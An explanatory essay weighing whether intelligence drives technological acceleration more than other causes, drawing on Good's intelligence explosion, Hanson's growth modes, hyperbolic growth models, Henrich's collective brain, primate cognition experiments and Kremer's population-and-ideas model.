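# Is intelligence a special driver of technological acceleration, or one of many?

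## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Technological acceleration is an increase in the rate at which technology, or the economy that depends on it, grows. Farming, steam power, electricity, the telegraph and the computer each started a period of unusually fast growth, whether in food, power, messages or calculations. Many forecasts predict that artificial intelligence (AI) will speed up growth more than any earlier technology, on the grounds that people use intelligence to invent all the others. The main arguments about whether intelligence is special in this way are older than the AI systems now in use.

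The best-known argument that intelligence is a special driver comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a still better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

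Good had sketched the idea three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scale it up at many times the expense to that of a human baby, educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". His claim was comparative from the start, so testing it means looking at how fast other things have grown. Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he would have bet against one. His predicted dates were poor. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1965 he expected the machine before 2000. These errors count against his sense of timing more than against the mechanism he proposed, which doesn't specify when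 the machine would be built.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) broke the argument into three steps: AI will reach human level, soon afterwards it will surpass the most intelligent person, and soon after that it will exceed that person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. Each step assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. Good's reasoning supports the last step. That step is also the easiest to doubt, because a machine that is slightly better at design has to produce a successor that is better by enough to keep the process going. If each round of improvement is harder than the one before, the gains may shrink to very little.

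The usual reply to Good is that his mechanism is a feedback loop, a process whose output helps to produce more of the same output, and that such loops are common outside intelligence too. More food supports more farmers, who grow more food, and computers help engineers to design better computers. Both views appear in the history of the word "singularity", a popular name for the moment when progress becomes too fast to follow. The mathematician John von Neumann used it in the 1950s for the ever-faster progress of technology in general. Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who made the word popular, noted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge thought superhuman intellect was essential. Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

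### Three positions

On one view, intelligence lies behind every acceleration, past and future. Every crop, engine and telegraph line began with somebody's idea, so whatever increases the supply of good ideas should speed up everything else. *News just in*, by the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026), gives a simple version. Bacteria with unlimited food keep doubling every few hours, whereas people can think, and so can find ways to raise their own rate of growth. But intelligence was present in every century, so its presence alone cannot explain why growth sped up in some centuries and not in others. For intelligence to explain that, there must have been a change in how much each mind could do, how many minds there were or how well they worked together.

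The economist Robin Hanson is the main source of a rival view, that AI would be the next in a series of accelerations with a common cause other than intelligence. Hanson (1998), *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, described the world economy as passing through hunting, farming and industry, each growing much faster than the last. In *A History Of Foom*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he attributed these changes in turn to the ability to copy other people's behaviour, long-range trade in seeds and animals, and networks of specialists who told each other what worked. All three are better ways to share innovations, and none requires people to be cleverer than before. On this account, a machine mind might matter chiefly because people could copy it whole, without one mind having to teach another.

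Hanson acknowledges that many things changed at about the same time in each transition, so it is hard to identify the one that enabled the rest. There are also only three transitions to learn from. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay by Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel published with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, rejects the analogy with earlier phases of history and treats Good's explosion as a qualitatively new event. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson's long exchange on the question with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

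A third group of writers sees AI as one general-purpose technology among several. Economists use that term for a technology that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, with electricity as the standard example. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool whose effects arrive as people learn to use it, rather than as something like a separate species. Normal technologies can still have large effects, since they count electricity and the internet among them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress will. Their disagreement with Good's successors is mainly about whether a sufficiently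 capable machine could overcome those limits itself, in which case past experience of slow adoption would be a poor guide.

These positions answer somewhat different questions, so a person can hold parts of more than one. The claim about intelligence is about causes, Hanson's series is about a historical pattern, and the comparison with electricity is mostly about how quickly effects spread. Kapoor and his colleagues, for example, want evidence on how far AI can improve itself, which is Good's subject. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) takes the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously and also describes it as the next, and possibly last, in Hanson's series.

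### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Arguments about feedback loops turn on how strong the feedback is, and one short equation covers most of the possibilities:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the size of whatever is growing, and dA/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time. The constant k sets the pace. The exponent r, the returns parameter, determines how the gain changes as A grows. When r = 1, doubling A doubles the gain. Growth is then exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate and the doubling time (the time A takes to double) stay constant. When r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the gain, so the percentage growth rate falls as A grows. When r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the gain, so the percentage growth rate rises as A grows and each doubling takes less time than the one before. This is called hyperbolic growth.

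For example, suppose three quantities start at 1 and initially grow by 10% a year (k = 0.1). They differ only in r.

| Years from the start | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

With r = 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 years and the second takes 11.7. With r = 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years. With r = 1.5, the first three doublings take 5.9, 4.1 and 2.9 years, and the doubling times keep shrinking so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years.

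The early years of the table look much alike, so it is hard in practice to tell which value of r applies. Any r above 1 eventually leads to infinity, but at r = 1.01 this takes 1,000 years, and the figure for year 20 is 7.5, compared with 7.4 at r = 1. Few measurements of real growth are precise enough to detect that difference. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that estimates of AI progress are much too rough to show whether r is above 1 if its true value is close to 1. He also shows that the equation makes infinity look easier to reach than it is, because it ignores the time a real feedback loop takes to complete each cycle.

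Nothing countable becomes infinite, so a model that reaches infinity on a certain date is wrong by that date at the latest. In a famous example from 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of past world population, and the curve went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. The curve itself was serious work. By the figures in Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, it had population doubling about every 30 years in 1960, every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Each doubling time is roughly half the time then left before the curve reached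 infinity, which is the pattern r = 2 produces.

The curve's projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs. After that, the actual population fell below the curve, and today it is somewhat more than 8 billion. This would not have surprised von Foerster. According to *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026), he expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold population down. Ord reads hyperbolic models of AI similarly. He doubts that anyone in the field expects real infinities, and he takes the infinite date as a sign that some cause the equation leaves out must take over before then. The date doesn't show what that cause is or how early it acts. With population, it was acting more than thirty years before the infinite date. Until that cause takes over, a hyperbolic model can still be useful if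 it describes a long stretch of growth better than an exponential does.

### Intelligence and its missing unit

Most of these authors use "intelligence" to mean ability across many mental tasks. Good's machine surpasses people at "all the intellectual activities", so a program that only plays chess would not qualify. Hutter mentions a collection of more than seventy definitions and prefers one he helped formulate, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Chalmers distinguishes intelligence from speed, as does the AI researcher Toby Walsh. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) includes one of Walsh's objections to the idea that an intelligence explosion is inevitable: however fast a dog thinks, it will never beat a decent human player at chess.

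Walsh also objects that it is unclear how to measure intelligence. This is the harder objection for anyone comparing intelligence with other drivers of growth, because energy can be measured in joules and people can be counted, but intelligence has no agreed unit. Ord separates two difficulties. First, people disagree about which ability, or mixture of abilities, should count as intelligence. Second, even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not show whether one system is twice as intelligent as another or only slightly more intelligent.

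The choice of scale can change the apparent shape of growth. Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 100 points a year, its Elo rating grows linearly, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. In the growth equation, the same program has r = 0 when measured in Elo and r = 1 when measured in odds.

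Some changes of scale can even make a finite measure infinite. Hutter imagines a world that consists only of chess, where perfect play counts as an intelligence of 1 and a program improves steadily until it reaches 1. If we report 1/(1 − I) instead of the program's score I, the result becomes infinite when its play becomes perfect. Hutter finds the original scale more sensible, since a program at 1 is not infinitely better than one at 0.999. Ord gives a more practical example. If an AI system stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, its average time between failures becomes infinite, while its share of correct answers only reaches 100%. He adds that switching between a measure and its logarithm, as with odds and Elo, never creates or removes an infinity, so some conclusions survive a change of scale.

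Intelligence can still be real and important, but the claim that "intelligence is growing hyperbolically" is incomplete without a scale for measuring intelligence. A chart of AI test scores and a chart of steam engine power use different scales, so comparing them cannot settle which grew faster. Comparisons are safer when they use effects that people can count, such as output, prices, speed or the number of discoveries.

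### Five questions for every case

The cases differ so much that comparing them requires a common set of questions. The five below were written for this comparison, and no one cited above proposed them as a test.

1. Does the thing help to produce more of itself?
2. How widely do people use it?
3. Did total growth speed up?
4. What held it back?
5. How far could it go before it met physical limits?

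Good's argument depends on the answer to question 1. Question 2 distinguishes a general-purpose technology from one that transforms a single industry. Question 3 is needed because a small sector can double every year while the economy around it grows no faster than before. The last two questions are easy to confuse. The laws of nature set a physical limit, but growth often stops far short of it. Ord lists several ceilings that AI might reach first: the best possible silicon chip may fall well below what physics permits, the best possible neural network well below the best possible program, and the data needed to learn some skills may not exist.

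Intelligence would be a special driver if it had a strong feedback loop, very wide use and a lot of room to improve, and if whatever held back the other drivers did not also hold it back. The case for treating it as special would be weaker if farming or computing had the same combination of traits.

World population is a good first test case because people produce more people, and every part of the economy uses them. Population growth sped up for centuries, until the rate peaked in the 1960s. It then slowed because people chose to have fewer children, which weakened the feedback loop itself while there was still plenty of room. Von Foerster and his colleagues had named crowding as the eventual limit and written that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death", but as Cohen told Gibbs, von Foerster had not allowed for that choice.

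## Human brains and human culture

No other ape has had a population curve like the one von Foerster fitted for humans. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split about six million years ago, a short time in evolution. People have since settled almost every part of the world, while chimpanzees still live only in parts of Africa. Brains in the human lineage roughly tripled in size over the last few million years, according to *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, so the obvious explanation is that people became more intelligent and that their population growth and spread followed from this. Writers who regard intelligence as the main cause of progress cite this case more than any other.

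The main rival explanation is that human power comes mostly from culture, meaning the skills and knowledge that people learn from one another. On this view, a lone human is not very capable, and no single person could have invented all the know-how that people share.

### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

Yudkowsky first made the case for brains in a dialogue, *Surprised by Brains* (2008). Two observers who have watched life evolve but have never seen an intelligent creature argue about the first humans. The Believer expects brains and language to produce complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic answers that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing so, and that these creatures have no ribosomes (the parts of a cell that make proteins) of their own to build with. The objections sound sensible, but history has refuted them. Even the Believer was too cautious.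 The boldest forecast in the dialogue is that a billion years from now, brains might design a machine of a thousand parts in only a decade.

Yudkowsky accepted that the dialogue was only an analogy and settled nothing. One reader called it a brilliant parable about what is possible, with no bearing on what is probable. That seems right, because the dialogue shows how badly a reasonable observer could have misjudged brains but gives no reason to expect a similar surprise from machines.

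In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to work out how much intelligence a given amount of effort produces, and whether further gains take more effort as intelligence grows. In the human case, natural selection supplied the effort. By his figures, about 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a small brain, and *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If each improvement had required ten times as much selection as the one before, the second period should have been far longer. The brain also did not need to grow a hundredfold. Yudkowsky concludes that intelligence rose roughly in proportion to the total amount of selection, or somewhat faster.

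He also reasons that if returns had fallen steeply, other species should have had time to catch up, with chimpanzees starting to use simple speech while early humans were still struggling towards grammar. Poison fits this pattern, since millions of species are poisonous and none has pulled far ahead of the rest. This check is weaker than it looks, because humans still had close rivals in Eurasia 70,000 years ago, including Neanderthals and Denisovans.

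Natural selection improved brains from outside, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would supply the effort itself, and that effort would grow with its intelligence. Its growth would then depend heavily on the exact returns to effort. Suppose that intelligence A rises as E^p, where E is the total effort so far, and that the effort per year is proportional to A. Then r = 2 − 1/p in the growth equation. Steady returns (p = 1) give r = 1, which is exponential growth. Slightly rising returns (p = 1.25) give r = 1.2, which is hyperbolic growth, and slightly falling returns (p = 0.8) give r = 0.75, so the percentage growth rate falls over time. Yudkowsky's reading of the fossils, "in line or somewhat faster", therefore covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth. The fossil record cannot narrow this down further, because p has no definite value until somebody chooses a unit for intelligence.

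Yudkowsky doesn't give a growth rate. He expects any self-improving system either to stall, because it is too weak to make useful changes to itself, or to take off quickly, with only a narrow range of cases in between.

### His own caveats

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky writes that this "tells us very little". He thinks most of the difference between the species lies in how the brain works rather than its size. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, the process would have taken much less time.

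Yudkowsky's inference from brain size is indirect. The human brain consumes about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. Brains grew instead, so better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more worth the energy it uses. In *New report*, his summary of the paper, he stresses that this growth is evidence about fitness, meaning success in leaving descendants, and not a measure of how intelligence scales with brain size. High intelligence doesn't guarantee many descendants, since John von Neumann, his example of extreme intelligence, had one child.

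A more serious difficulty is that years are a poor measure of effort. As early humans came to rely on intelligence, they may have competed more on it and less on strength, so the last two million years may have involved far more selection on brains than the dates suggest. Returns could then have fallen without any visible change in the timing. Yudkowsky grants that selection probably did intensify, but replies with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises its bearers' fitness by a small fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of N it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations. Mutations with much smaller advantages are less likely to spread and take far longer, so he argues that brain evolution should have stalled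 if each improvement had become nearly worthless.

He allows one exception, which is that tiny gains in ability would have brought a disproportionate reproductive advantage if everybody preferred mates who seemed even slightly more intelligent. This exception would not apply to a machine working on a scientific problem.

Reasoning from our own past is also subject to a selection effect. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask how hard it was to evolve, so its evolution here could have been very improbable. Building on work by Hanson and others, Yudkowsky compares evolution to a crowd of burglars with five hours to pick five locks, each of which takes ten or a hundred hours on average. The few who open all five in time spend roughly as long on the ten-hour locks as on the hundred-hour ones. By the same logic, the very improbable steps in evolution should be spread across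 the whole history of life on Earth, and the few million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans are too short to be a plausible example of one. A very improbable step could still have come earlier, before the first mouse-like mammals.

This defends Yudkowsky's reading of the fossils, but they are evidence only about intelligence up to the human level. He relies on other reasons to expect returns above that level. He argues that human minds are clumsy at many tasks they did not evolve for, and he knows of no reason why progress should get harder just past the point our species happened to reach.

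### Henrich's collective brain

Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard, points out that Neanderthals had larger brains than the people who replaced them, which is a problem for explanations based on brain size. In Metacast's interview transcript *Joseph Henrich* (2025), he suggests that the newcomers may have been worse than Neanderthals at processing information individually, but that better social institutions and more contact between groups could have given them an advantage. DNA suggests that Neanderthals in Europe lived in very small groups and that the expanding population was larger. Henrich calls a network of people who learn from each other a collective brain. Its power depends on its size and how well its members are connected.

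Much of Henrich's evidence concerns how little individuals can work out alone. European explorers stranded in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years regularly starved. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he mentions an expedition in Australia whose camels escaped. The camels did well, and their wild descendants still live there, because camels can smell water a mile away and can digest plants that would poison a person. Humans have lost many such abilities because cooking and other customs made them unnecessary.

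Bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide, shows that such customs can work even when people don't understand why. A quick rinse improves the taste, but the poison still builds up in the body over years. People in South America developed a long process that removes it. When traders took the plant to Africa without the process, people there fell ill. Henrich believes that such recipes improve because families copy their healthier neighbours, often without knowing which step matters. Hadza hunters in Tanzania likewise make excellent bows but could not tell researchers what would happen if they used a different wood.

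The starving explorers are weaker evidence than they first appear. They had weeks to solve problems that local people had solved over many generations. Their deaths show that intelligent people solve such problems slowly without inherited knowledge, but not that a less intelligent species could have built up that knowledge.

If a network of people holds knowledge collectively, it should lose some of that knowledge when it shrinks. Henrich gives the example of the Dorset, an Arctic people whom the Inuit displaced. He thinks the Dorset probably once had better technology. As they spread out, their languages diverged, groups lost touch with each other and tools disappeared.

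Tasmania is the most famous case and the most disputed. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Some thousands of years later, bone tools and fish bones vanish from its archaeological record. In 2004 Henrich proposed a model in which everybody tries to copy the most skilled of N people. The typical copy falls short by an amount α, while β measures how widely the attempts vary. The average skill then changes in each generation by

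−α + β(ln N + 0.58)

Most copies are worse than the original, but in a large population somebody may do better by luck or error, and everybody then copies that person. If α is how far the typical copy falls short of the original and β is how much copies vary, a population needs about 1,700 people to keep a skill going when α is eight times β, and about 4,500 when it is nine times β. A skill that is only a little harder to copy can therefore die out on an island of 4,000 people, a common estimate for Tasmania, while easier ones survive.

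Critics dispute both the facts and the model. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on the risks of their environment than on population size, so the Tasmanians may have had all the tools they needed. Giving up fish may have been sensible where seals and shellfish offered more food for less work. In 2016 the philosopher Krist Vaesen and three archaeologists challenged the wider claim that population size explains the complexity of tools, and Henrich and his colleagues defended it. Tasmania illustrates how the collective brain could fail, but it is poor evidence that this happened, because it is a single island with a patchy record and the loss of a tool does not show that people still needed it.

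### Children against apes

In *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues compared apes and young children directly by giving them the same tests. The subjects were 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, aged 3 to 21, and 105 children of about two and a half, and the tests took five hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. Some tasks involved the physical world and others involved dealing with other individuals. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did far better than both kinds of ape on the social ones.

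That pattern fits the cultural account, in which children start with an unusual talent for learning from others and catch up on everything else later. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that humans are better at all kinds of thinking from the start. But a two-year-old's brain is still developing, so equal performance at that age is weak evidence about adults.

The tests may also be too coarse. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons performed largely comparably to the apes, despite having smaller brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that ravens did about as well too. Either brain size matters less than most people think, or the tests miss much of what larger brains are good for.

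Another experiment looked for the build-up of knowledge itself. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave a three-stage puzzle box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three and four. Each stage built on the one before and gave a better reward. The student newspaper Felix's *Cumulative culture makes us different* (2012) reported that 1 of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage after 30 hours, and no capuchin had after 53 hours. A significant number of the children reached it within two and a half hours. CBS News' *Why chimps didn't invent computers* quotes Kevin Laland, one of the researchers, as saying in a podcast from the journal *Science* that five of the eight groups of children showed cumulative culture. The successful chimpanzee's solution did not spread, and training chimpanzees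 to demonstrate the method made little difference. The children who did well taught, imitated and shared rewards with each other.

In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the researcher Victoria Horner wondered whether the children would have been so relaxed if they had been working for sweets. She also did not think the results showed that chimpanzees lack cumulative culture altogether. In a later experiment, children working alone also reached the last stage of the puzzle, so individual ability may explain part of the gap that seemed to come from teaching and sharing in the first experiment.

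Chimpanzees can copy each other, but they seem reluctant to give up a method that already works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, only a small minority of chimpanzees switched to a better way of getting food after watching another chimpanzee use it. Most did switch once the researchers made the old method much less efficient. Children switch more readily. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, tested 167 children aged three to five, and most of those who had learned an inefficient method adopted the better one when they saw it.

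Wild chimpanzees may have built up some techniques over generations, such as cracking nuts with stones and digging for honey. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes the primatologist Christophe Boesch's case for this, based on more than 30 years of field studies. It notes that he had to infer the history because nobody saw it happen. If he is right, humans and chimpanzees differ in how much culture they accumulate, and the difference need not come from a uniquely human ability.

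### One feedback loop

Proponents of the cultural account still have to explain why only one lineage accumulated so much culture. Henrich describes a start-up problem. Brain tissue needs a lot of energy, and an animal can use that tissue to solve problems alone or to learn from others. Where nobody nearby knows much, an animal gains little by learning from others, so the culture that would reward social learning never develops. He thinks several things helped our ancestors overcome this problem two or three million years ago. The climate was changing slowly enough that the previous generation's knowledge was still useful, but fast enough to make inborn habits less so. Living on the ground left their hands free for tools, and predators may have driven them into groups of perhaps a few hundred, where somebody was likely to be doing something worth copying. They were also already large-brained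 primates. Henrich's explanation thus includes a threshold of intelligence, though he does not think intelligence alone was enough to start the process.

Once culture existed, it could in turn favour the evolution of better brains. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems et al., 2016) compared two closely related species in zoos, where their surroundings were alike. The Sumatran species, which is more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean one. We would expect this result if species with more chances to learn from others also evolve greater individual ability, although two species are very few to generalise from. In humans, the same process could have kept reinforcing itself, as larger brains held more culture and more culture made the benefits of larger brains outweigh their drawbacks.

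If so, we can't divide the credit cleanly between intelligence and culture. Yudkowsky similarly argues that the more of human success we attribute to numbers and writing, the less remains for the individual brain to explain, but that chimpanzees who could pass skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. He then considers the objection that the ability to accumulate knowledge was perhaps a single threshold, and that humans, having crossed it, should expect no comparable gain from further intelligence. He answers that humans may have only just crossed it, since they share ideas slowly, through speech and text, and can't copy a complete skill from one head to another. But he admits that the first 1% of sharing might bring more than the remaining 99%. He thinks growth records are unlikely to settle the matter.

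The last 10,000 years help to separate the effects of larger brains from those of better sharing. Henrich says human brains have shrunk over that time, and concludes that people have been getting less intelligent as specialists divided up the work. That conclusion is weakly supported, since he puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at only 0.24. But farming, cities and industry all arrived while brains were getting smaller, so larger brains cannot have caused those accelerations. Better sharing could have, and Hanson thinks it drives growth in general.

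Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from the same period. People invented farming, science and computers but could not use the gains to make their brains larger or faster. Advances led to more knowledge and more people, which led to further advances, while the brain stayed almost fixed. An AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and design, so he expects its growth to be much steeper. Human history cannot confirm this, because nobody has yet been able to improve their own brain in this way.

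### Copying whole minds

If human technological progress came mostly from copying and sharing ideas, AI might still cause a large acceleration, through faster copying and sharing rather than greater intelligence. A person needs about twenty years to learn their culture's knowledge and skills, while a trained AI system can be running in a thousand places the same day. Its copies can also exchange what they learn far faster than people can talk. When the interviewer suggested this to Henrich, he agreed that AI has great potential for expanding the collective brain.

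Henrich worried that AI systems would be too alike. Many innovations began as copying mistakes or chance meetings, and wars, epidemics and bad weather have kept forcing societies to try something new. In his Tasmanian model, perfect copying reduces the loss α to zero, but if every copy also makes the same attempt, the variation β falls to zero as well, and skill stops improving. A million identical systems might then contribute little more than one. Henrich thought that keeping many different versions could solve this, in which case the diversity of AI systems would matter as well as their number.

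In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), the sociologist Evans and two colleagues, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, take the collective view further. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation such as language, writing and bureaucracy, and that AI will continue the series. They point to language models that reason in writing before they answer. On hard problems, these models tend to produce something like a debate between several points of view, and the researchers found that this debate accounts for the models' greater accuracy. The result supports the claim that good reasoning resembles a discussion. It also shows that a single system can hold the discussion by itself, which makes "individual" and "collective" intelligence harder to tell apart in machines than in people.

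Yudkowsky doubts that adding more minds would help much without other improvements. He notes that Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a match against a large crowd of players who chose their moves together. He ranks better design of minds first, then greater size or speed, then greater numbers. But chess is a hard test for a crowd because each move is a single decision, which leaves little work to divide. Science and industry contain many separate problems, so a large number of competent copies should be worth more there.

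Chimpanzees gained nothing from human progress, because they could not inherit human genes or understand most human ideas. When one group of people developed a better plough or a new crop, other people could copy it and catch up. AI could produce both kinds of advance. People can use a medicine or a proof that an AI system discovers, but they cannot copy improvements in the system itself into their own brains.

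## Farming, industry and the long record of economic growth

Farming and industry both spread by copying and changed the growth rate of the world economy. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) estimates that world population grew less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, about 0.04% a year from then until AD 1, and about 2% a year in the 1960s. Anyone who expects AI to speed up the whole economy is predicting a change on this scale.

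There are two main readings of the record. Hanson sees a few separate jumps, each to a new and much faster steady rate. The economist Michael Kremer and, later, David Roodman of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy see one long acceleration, in which farming and industry are bumps. As AI Impacts notes in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*, someone who believes in jumps might expect slower growth for now than someone who believes in continuous acceleration, and then perhaps a sudden change to a much faster rate.

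Nobody measured economic output before modern times. Researchers estimate it for earlier periods by multiplying population by an income close to subsistence, so the output figures for most of the record are little more than population counts. This method is based on the theory that better technology used to produce more people rather than richer ones. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, found support for this theory by comparing countries. Before industry, places with more productive land or more advanced technology had denser populations but not much higher incomes.

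### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson describes history as a sequence of growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady rate. To look for them, he took the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world output and replaced the oldest with newer population estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. He then searched for the combination of exponential curves that best fit the resulting 54 data points on a logarithmic scale, where a 10% error counts the same in every era.

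Simply adding curves together worked well with four of them, but one had a doubling time of 58 years and matched no recognisable kind of economy. Hanson preferred to combine three curves with a formula that lets each takeover be sudden or gradual:

(x^c + y^c)^(1/c)

Here x is the old mode's contribution and y is the new mode's. When c is large, the total is close to the larger of the two, so growth changes abruptly once the new mode overtakes the old. When c is close to zero, the two modes depend on each other and the change is slow. The best fit has c = 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and c = 0.094 for industry, which also made farms more productive.

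| Mode | Doubling time | Times faster than the mode before | Became the larger contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 | AD 2020 |

The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. It was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he attributed the difference to the slow transition to industry, which his fit made only half complete in 2020. His formula implies that output should have been growing by about 5.5% a year by 2020, fast enough to double in under 13 years, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry, on which the whole extrapolation depends, therefore already looks too short.

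Hanson then assumed that a future mode would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones did. Dividing 6.3 years by 144 gives a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, and dividing it by 246 gives 1.3 weeks. He took a third ratio from biology. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, roughly 150 times more slowly than the hunting economy grew, and applying the same speed-up to industry gives just over two weeks. He called the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

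The precision is misleading. Only two of the ratios compare one economy with another, since brain size is not economic output, and two numbers can easily be close together by chance. A log-normal distribution is a common choice for quantities that vary by large factors. If the speed-ups follow one, the standard 95% range from two examples puts the next doubling time anywhere between less than an hour and about twelve years, which would be no acceleration at all.

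The answer also depends on how one counts transitions. In Hanson's four-curve version, the industrial revolution becomes two smaller steps, which sped up growth by factors of about 15 and 4. If the next step were like one of these, the economy would double every year or every four years, respectively, instead of every two weeks. Both versions fit the past about equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%.

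Dates are even harder to estimate. If each mode multiplied output by as much as the one before, the next should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson wrote. Other assumptions gave him dates between 2067 and 2120. When he refitted the model using only data up to 1900, the doubling time for industry hardly changed, but the year in which industry would become the larger contribution moved from 2020 to about 2060. In another version of the abstract, Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within a century, and two transitions can't support a much stronger claim.

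In Hanson's brief account of why modes change, many processes grow faster than the economy around them, but nearly all slow down because they depend on the rest of it. Very rarely, one changes the economy so deeply that everything else speeds up to match. He suggests that a faster mode may need an economy of some minimum size or density before it can start, which would explain why people did not industrialise 5,000 years ago. He doesn't expect many more modes, because growth would probably reach physical limits within a few decades. Even if the economy took two years to double, twenty doublings in forty years would make it a million times larger.

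### From people to ideas and back

Kremer began with a mechanism and then looked for its traces in the data. His model has three steps.

1. More people have more ideas. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Technology A then grows at the percentage rate gP, where P is population and g is how inventive each person is.
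2. Ideas raise output. A field can feed only so many families, but everybody can use the same method of growing wheat without using it up. Output is A × P^(2/3). The exponent is below 1 because land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last.
3. Output feeds more people. Output per person is A/P^(1/3). When this is above subsistence, population grows until it falls back. The population that the land can support is therefore proportional to A³, so technology that is 10% better supports 33% more people.

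Because population follows the cube of technology, its percentage growth rate is three times that of technology, or 3gP. The yearly increase in population is that rate times P:

dP/dt = 3gP²

This is the growth equation with r = 2, the same value that von Foerster's curve produced. The acceleration comes from ideas, because if technology stood still, population would rise to the limit of the land and stop. If technology improved at a fixed percentage rate, population would grow only exponentially.

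Kremer found that each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual population growth, using population estimates that go back a million years. The relationship also held in the data after 200 BC alone and in three other sets of population estimates. It applies to the total number of people who can share ideas, even slowly, and not to the populations of single countries. Belgium, for example, had fewer people than Zaire but could use inventions made by just as many people.

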